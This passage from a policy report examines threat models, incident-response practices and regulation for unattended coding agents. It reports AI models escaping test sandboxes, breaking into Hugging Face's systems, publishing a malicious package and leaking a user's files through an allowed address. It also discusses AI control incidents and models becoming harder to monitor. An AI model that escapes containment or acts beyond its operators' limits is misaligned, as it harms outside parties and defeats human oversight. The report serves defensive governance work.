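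The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long sessions, because the harness may condense earlier text to make room, which can remove an important restriction. It also suggests running agents during office hours at first, and at night only after the controls have proved effective.

### The ten US practices

An executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" made US agencies replace "AI" with "SI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST has not altered its older publications, so a search for official guidance needs to include both terms.

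The federal definition of an SI agent covers a generative model with software that gives it tools to act, so the example agent qualifies. The new term does not imply a more powerful system. CAISI, the NIST centre that tested agent hijacking in 2025, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and the initials CAISSI.

That centre wrote the ten practices of October 2026 with the NSA and CISA. They mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that they particularly emphasise unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Australia's November guidance on testing environments also concerns this kind of work. The US practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents, so the example company has to decide which ones fit.

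| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

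Unlike most security guidance, the practices focus on control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If the example company followed this advice, it would have to reconsider any threat it had rated as rare on the grounds that an agent would first have to find a forgotten password.

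The technical controls include single-use infrastructure, limits on communication between agents, and a monitored gateway for any network access. Organisations should also write a policy that sets out the response to particular events, and have software enforce it. One control, blocking ways for an agent to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), matters little to a company that only rents a model.

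Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing test sandboxes. The guidance recommends using outside auditors, involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart work, and having both people and AI systems test the controls before use. Johnson also reports that METR's president told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests.

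Some of the work is unfinished. The practices tell organisations to score the severity of incidents but leave questions about the scores for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on incident response and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These changes would help the example company, which has the logs of a run but depends on its vendor to explain why the model acted as it did.

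### NIST's attack taxonomy and planned control overlays

NIST's draft attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to reduce the damage. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents to the previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

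NIST (2026) says the taxonomy is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and that it should provide a common language for later standards. The example company could use it to describe attackers more precisely by their capabilities and knowledge. A stranger who can open issues but knows nothing about the company's setup, for example, differs in both from an employee who can edit the instruction file. But the taxonomy covers attacks, so it doesn't cover an agent that breaks a limit without anyone's influence.

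Security controls for agents are further behind. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, and an overlay selects some of these controls and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. By December 2026 the project page listed an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft of either agent overlay.

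A NIST overlay for single agents could be very useful to the example company, because the company's defences would correspond to controls that auditors already know how to check. Until NIST publishes one, the company has to choose the controls itself and justify them to its auditors.

### Standards and frameworks elsewhere

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a UK code of practice, and its 13 principles include protecting assets, evaluating threats and testing. CyberMaterial's *NCSC Releases Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC's May advice describes the standard as a framework for best practice. Because the standard covers AI systems in general, a team modelling threats to a coding agent would need to add those that come from its shell, harness and repository access.

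ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including regular risk assessments. Certification shows that an auditor examined the organisation's process, which could still miss an access token stored in the wrong place. ICAEW gives an example from ordinary cyber security. The software company Beacon lists certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, yet in August 2026 an intruder used compromised credentials to enter its systems and probably copied its customer database.

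Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The example company could use it to decide who is accountable for the agent, but would still have to work out that a test file can affect the release pipeline.

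TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. The guide covers emergencies, which are only one part of a threat model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also concentrates on incidents. Its framework, AI-IRS, is used to evaluate whether an organisation can observe what an AI system is doing and contain the part that has gone wrong. According to AI-IRS, an organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may have to shut down far more than necessary. For instance, if the example agent shared an account with other automated tools, the company might have to stop them all.

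### The UK and US advice applied to the example agent

The NCSC's August advice and the ten US practices are the most specific of these documents. Together they support most of the defences the company has already chosen, but they leave many decisions to the agent's owner.

| Subject | NCSC, August | NIST, NSA and CISA, October | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Write down what is in scope and the red lines | Give the agent clear instructions and limits | Which actions to forbid outright |
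| Isolation | Use several layers and check them regularly | Use single-use infrastructure | Whether microVMs are strong enough |
| Network | Deny access by default | Use a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway | Which packages to put in the mirror |
| Access | Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | Allow only the access that the task needs | Which repositories to include, and when tokens expire |
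| Shutdown | Be able to halt the agent immediately | Write a policy that software enforces | Which events end a run, and who may restart it |
| Outsiders | Make the agent's activity easy to trace to its operator | Give affected parties a way to report incidents | Who answers reports at night |

The last row adds to the company's threat model. If the example agent damages a stranger's server, the stranger needs to find out whose agent it is and how to report the problem. Turner mentions network addresses that others can trace to their owner, and identifying information in outgoing messages. These measures could have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. They work only for traffic that uses the company's own route out, so an agent that has taken over someone else's computer might still be hard to trace.

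For shutdown, the NCSC also recommends being able to cut off the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stop its process. The company should therefore block the agent's requests to the model at the same time as it deletes the microVM.

The network levels are less helpful. The example agent is at level 2, with the mirror as the only entry on its list. OpenAI's agents were arguably also at level 2, because they were supposed to reach a package service but not the public internet. The levels describe what an agent can contact directly, so the company still has to check where each approved service can connect.

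Heaton calls level 2 "the control that closes the leak route". That is too strong, since Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker through an approved address. Moving the example agent to level 3 would require removing the mirror, which would stop the agent from testing most package repairs. The company has to decide whether the extra protection is worth that loss.

The US practices also ask for severity scores, without supplying a scale. The company could write its own:

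| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | The gateway repeatedly refuses requests to an unlisted address | End the run and find out what blocked the repair |
| Minor | The agent uses a forgotten password to read another company repository | Pause the agent and cancel the password |
| Serious | The agent deletes data that other teams need | Pause the agent, restore the data and revise the threat model |
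| Severe | The agent gets into someone else's system | Shut everything down and tell the people affected; a senior manager decides on any restart |

The examples need to be concrete enough for the person on call to choose a row without arguing about definitions.

Neither document can determine how much risk the company should accept. A second reviewer for sensitive files would reduce the chance of merging a hidden weakness, but would also delay every repair to those files. The company could start by running the agent during office hours, as the NCSC suggests, but it would have to decide how many weeks without a serious incident justify running it at night.

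### Which parts of a threat model each document supplies

The main security documents help with different parts of a threat model. In the table below, "much" means a team could use the material with few changes, "some" means the team would have to supply most of the details, and "little" means the document barely covers the subject, if at all. The controls column rates how useful the advice is, since none of these documents is binding by itself.

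The NIST taxonomy describes attackers, and the ten US practices complement it well because they cover agents that nobody has attacked. None of the documents scores "much" for assets. That will probably remain true, because only a company knows which of its credentials, files and services matter most.

| Document | Assets | Adversaries | Boundaries | Uninstructed actions | Controls | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
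| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Some | Some | Some | Some | Much | Much |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Some | Little | Much | Some | Much | Some |
| Ten US practices, October 2026 | Some | Little | Some | Much | Much | Much |
| NIST attack taxonomy, draft of November 2026 | Some | Much | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| NIST overlays for agents | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
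| ETSI EN 304 223 | Some | Some | Some | Little | Much | Some |

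## Why has no major regulator made such a threat model binding?

No major regulator appears to require a threat model specifically for an agent that runs code without per-action approval. But several laws already make some companies assess the same dangers under other names. An EU law that takes full effect in December 2027 will require something very similar from makers of agent software.

A regulator here means a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for private companies, which NIST, the NCSC and AISI lack. A requirement is binding if a company that ignores it can be fined, ordered to stop or barred from a market. Voluntary guidance can become binding when someone with authority adopts it. For example, NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes a control on threat modelling, and a US agency can write that control into a supplier's contract.

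### What existing laws require

Most of these laws call for a "risk assessment", which can cover the same topics as a threat model but need not identify trust boundaries.

| Law | What it requires | Does it apply to the example agent in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks | Only indirectly, through the developer of its model |
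| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management throughout the system's life | No. Repairing builds is not a listed use, and most of the duties start in December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software sold in the EU document a cybersecurity risk assessment | Not yet. From December 2027 it covers agent software the company buys |
| EU and UK data protection law | Security that matches the risk to personal data | Yes, if the company is covered and the agent handles personal data, such as names in a repository |
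| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms identify technology risks and reassess them after major changes | Only if the company is a financial firm |
| US Safeguards Rule | Many non-bank financial firms write a risk assessment with criteria for evaluating threats | Only if the company is one of those firms |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | No |
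| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other firms test whether important services would survive severe disruption | Only if such a firm's important services depend on the agent |
| China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI | Some services offered to the public undergo a security assessment | No, because the agent is an internal tool |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Owners of designated critical systems assess cyber risks every year | Only if the agent can affect such a system |

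The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a threat model. Manufacturers will have to analyse the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use, including the environment it runs in and the assets it needs to protect. They will also have to keep the assessment up to date, limit the ways an attacker could get in and supply the product with secure default settings. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws since September 2026.

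The act doesn't mention agents that run code, so how it will apply to them is partly inference. Unattended use is clearly foreseeable when a product includes a mode that skips permission prompts. If a coding agent's sandbox is off by default, its maker may also struggle to argue that the default settings are secure. But the act covers products, so it won't apply to a harness that a company builds for its own use. It also won't stop a customer from giving a well-designed agent an access token for production systems.

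Financial supervisors already have more power over the companies that use agents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. If a bank let the example agent change the bank's software at night, a supervisor could reasonably treat that as a major change and ask for the risk assessment. The bank could satisfy the act without answering every question in such a threat model, but it would struggle to justify having no assessment.

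US federal law has no equivalent for companies in general. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own laws, including California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which, as signed, applies from January 2027.

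SB 53 is unusual in covering a developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that threshold, and a build agent's worst mistake probably would too.

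### The EU code for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for their developers to comply. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must still meet their legal duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from these developers.

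A developer that signs the code agrees to:

1. Identify the systemic risks of its model, always including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks.
2. Write scenarios in which each risk could occur.
3. Model the pathways that could lead to it, and estimate its probability and severity.
4. Name the attackers that its security must withstand, including insiders.
5. Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would make that explanation wrong.

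This is recognisably a threat model. The code's glossary notes that people often use "risk modelling" and "threat modelling" interchangeably, but it uses the first term because the second has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The code also counts AI models among the possible insiders, which many companies' threat models would not.

The code requires a new assessment when, for example, a model gains additional tools. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of finding out about it.

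However, the code applies to models, not to the systems people build with them. A developer should consider the software that it can reasonably foresee surrounding its model, so it would have to consider that customers will give the model a shell. But nobody has to record that one customer's agent holds a token for every private repository, which may determine how much damage the agent can do.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

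The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict or recall a model.

The EU began by requesting information from companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 had received a request by late August. OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests about their incidents in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

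The European Commission's main questions, set out in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, required the companies to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether any affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. These questions resemble a review of a threat model after an incident. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

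*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach of the act over these incidents.

A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents can easily miss one. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The EU has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the AI Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

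### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes a test?

The Commission says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. On that view, a developer has to control a model's risks long before anyone can buy it.

Some lawyers disagree, because the act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

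The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not clearly fit this definition, because the developers intended a simulation but the effects on Hugging Face and others were real.

The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that were already on sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The code generally treats versions with fewer safeguards as part of the same model, so a developer that signed it would struggle to exclude them from its risk assessment. The case is weaker for a research model the company never released. Stanciuc reports that, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg,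 an incident could even then count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The answer matters less to companies that only use agents. The owner of the example agent couldn't call its work a laboratory test, because the agent works on a real repository, but the act places few duties on the owner anyway.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The EU's stated reason for not writing a new rule is that the AI Act already covers agents. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports Henna Virkkunen's view that it does so because it is technology-neutral and has provisions on generative AI and risk reduction. In October, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported that the EU still considered the act powerful enough. The other explanations below are inferences from how the laws work and who enforces them.

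The best-supported explanation is that the AI Act sorts AI by use or by model, not by what a program can do on a computer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. That list covers a CV-sorting program that can access only CVs, but not an agent that repairs builds, even if the agent can delete a customer database. This makes sense for a law concerned with unfair decisions, but it misses harm from excessive access.

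Responsibility is also divided. The model's developer knows how often the model leaves a sandbox in tests, the harness maker controls the default settings, and the company using the agent chooses its credentials, so none of them could write the whole threat model alone. This is an obstacle to a single rule, but regulators could still give each party separate duties.

A simpler explanation is that the organisations with the most detailed advice, such as NIST, the NCSC and AISI, can't enforce it. This helps to explain the lack of a binding threat model in the US and UK, but not in the EU, where the AI Office has both expert advisers and the power to fine.

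US policy has probably mattered too. Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposes international AI regulation because of its effect on innovation, according to a Politico report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Similar concerns have had some effect in Europe, where the EU delayed key parts of the AI Act after industry complaints, according to Axios. Neither fact shows that anyone proposed a binding threat model for agents and then dropped it.

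Most of the incidents that drew regulators' attention became public after July 2026, and US agencies defined a "control incident" only in October. Legislators in 2024 had little evidence that agents would break into outside systems without being told to. This explains the wording of older laws well, but with each new incident it becomes a less convincing reason for the lack of binding rules.

Agents change faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of its high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years later. Even the code, from July 2025, is already dated. It defines one kind of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened test network cost $168. Nobody was defending that network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable,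 but a budget is a poor measure of what an attacker can now do.

The speed of AI development is a better argument against requiring a fixed list of controls than against requiring companies to think through the threats. A rule that required companies to keep a threat model up to date would not itself need rewriting every time a new AI model came out.

A shortage of staff explains weak enforcement better than it explains a missing rule, because a law can require companies to keep a threat model on file without requiring officials to read every one. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office gained its powers, according to Stan. That is about one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office working on AI safety. The Commission estimated that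 it would need 53 more full-time staff for a wider role supervising AI systems, according to a Council of the EU document.

### How medical devices and vehicles got threat analysis

In two industries, authorities already ask for threat analysis before a company can sell its product.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears many medical devices before sale. Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws, a list of software components, and evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure. The FDA's guidance, which is not binding, recommends including a threat model that covers the whole device system. But a manufacturer that leaves out the threat model still has to persuade the FDA that its device is secure, so the recommendation has considerable force in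 practice.

UN Regulation 155 goes further by requiring a vehicle manufacturer to identify the critical parts of each vehicle type, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", consider a list of threats in an annex, and test its defences. An approval authority checks the result and can refuse approval. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

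Several conditions made this feasible, and most are missing for coding agents.

| Condition | Medical devices and vehicles | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| A check before sale | Already existed, so cybersecurity became one more part of it | None for most software |
| One responsible company | The manufacturer | The model developer, harness maker and user share control |
| A stable product | The manufacturer controls most changes | A user can widen the agent's access in a minute |
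| Experienced inspectors | The authorities already approved these products | The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| Years of voluntary practice | The FDA first issued premarket cybersecurity guidance in 2014 | The first Five Eyes guidance on agents appeared in May 2026 |

The FDA took about nine years to get from that first premarket guidance to a specific legal requirement. On that timescale, it is unsurprising that there is no binding rule for agents seven months after the Five Eyes guidance. But agents are spreading much faster than connected medical devices did, so regulators may not have nine years.

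Medical device guidance also suggests a way to handle divided responsibility. A manufacturer can't secure the hospital network its device will join, but it can tell the hospital what kind of network it assumed and which settings are safe, and the FDA's guidance recommends that it do so. A harness maker could similarly state, for example, that its permission rules are not a security boundary and that unattended use requires a separate virtual machine. The company using the agent would then be responsible for meeting those conditions or explaining why it had not.

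### The case for a binding threat model

The best argument for a mandate is that other people bear some of the risk. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests, and the owners of the systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package had no say in how Anthropic isolated its own. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing damage to others. Competition adds to the problem, and Gori told Soares that AI companies remain under strong pressure to move quickly.

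Investigators can also compare a written threat model with what happened. If it lists the package service as a route to the internet, managers have to explain why they left the route open. If it doesn't, the omission shows that nobody traced where the service could connect. Without a written model, a company can more easily say that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

One team could write the core of the example agent's threat model, which is a few tables, in days. A company that can't spare that time probably shouldn't leave an agent with powerful credentials running overnight.

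The main objection is that companies would fill in a template and change nothing. This worry is serious because even competent threat modelling misses things, such as the faulty router in AISI's test network. A mandate would therefore work better if it also required testing the limits that the threat model describes. Similarly, an open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build up its own capacity to check what developers declare about themselves, because the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on those declarations.

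### The case for relying on general duties

With general duties, regulators avoid the difficulty of defining which agents a special rule would cover. If a rule covered agents that run code "without per-action approval", a company could escape it by adding an approval prompt before each command, even if its staff approved nearly everything. People often approve even clearly dangerous commands, so such a rule could encourage companies to adopt one of the weakest controls available.

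A duty to provide security that matches the risk has no such loophole. It applied to agents as soon as they appeared, and it can cover whatever replaces them. Courts and regulators can also use published guidance to decide what a careful company would have done, which gives the guidance some legal influence even though it is voluntary.

Liability can add pressure. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. It does not cover a company's business losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of an investigation.

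However, general duties often become clear only after something has gone wrong. The EU and its critics are still arguing about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. A small company is even less likely to know whether its sandbox is "appropriate" until a regulator or judge tells it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require. He suggested these might include cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem.

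### The case for waiting

A rule written in 2026 might require the wrong things. NIST's control overlays for agents and the US agencies' severity scores are unfinished, and researchers are still testing basic methods of limiting access. If legislators had required human approval in 2024, companies might now be spending money on approval prompts that people barely read.

Waiting could also settle how far existing law reaches. If the Commission opens formal cases and wins them, the EU may need little new law for model developers. If a court decides that escapes from tests fall outside the act, legislators will know which gap to close.

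However, waiting is risky because laws take years to apply. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and its main duties start more than three years later. A law adopted in December 2026 with the same delay would not take full effect until early 2030. A regulator that waits for settled science before drafting rules will probably be several generations of models behind.

### A narrower rule

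These arguments point towards a narrow requirement built mostly on existing law. This is a judgement, and no regulator has announced such a plan.

The EU could use technical standards under the Cyber Resilience Act to specify that a harness maker's risk assessment must cover unattended use, hostile text and actions that nobody instructed. The maker would also have to tell customers which protections it assumes they have. This would probably not require a new law, and the Act's main duties already have a start date.

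For companies that use agents, the duty should depend on what the agent can reach. An agent confined to a disposable machine with no valuable credentials would need no special paperwork. A company whose agent can change a production system, read sensitive data or contact outside systems would have to keep a written threat model and test the limits it relies on. The example agent would have needed a threat model in its original setup because it had a production token, and might still need one if its package mirror counts as a connection to outside systems.

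Regulators could ask for the threat model after an incident or during a spot check, so even a small office could enforce the rule. They would catch some bad threat models too late, but someone would have to write down what a powerful agent might do before a company could run it unattended.
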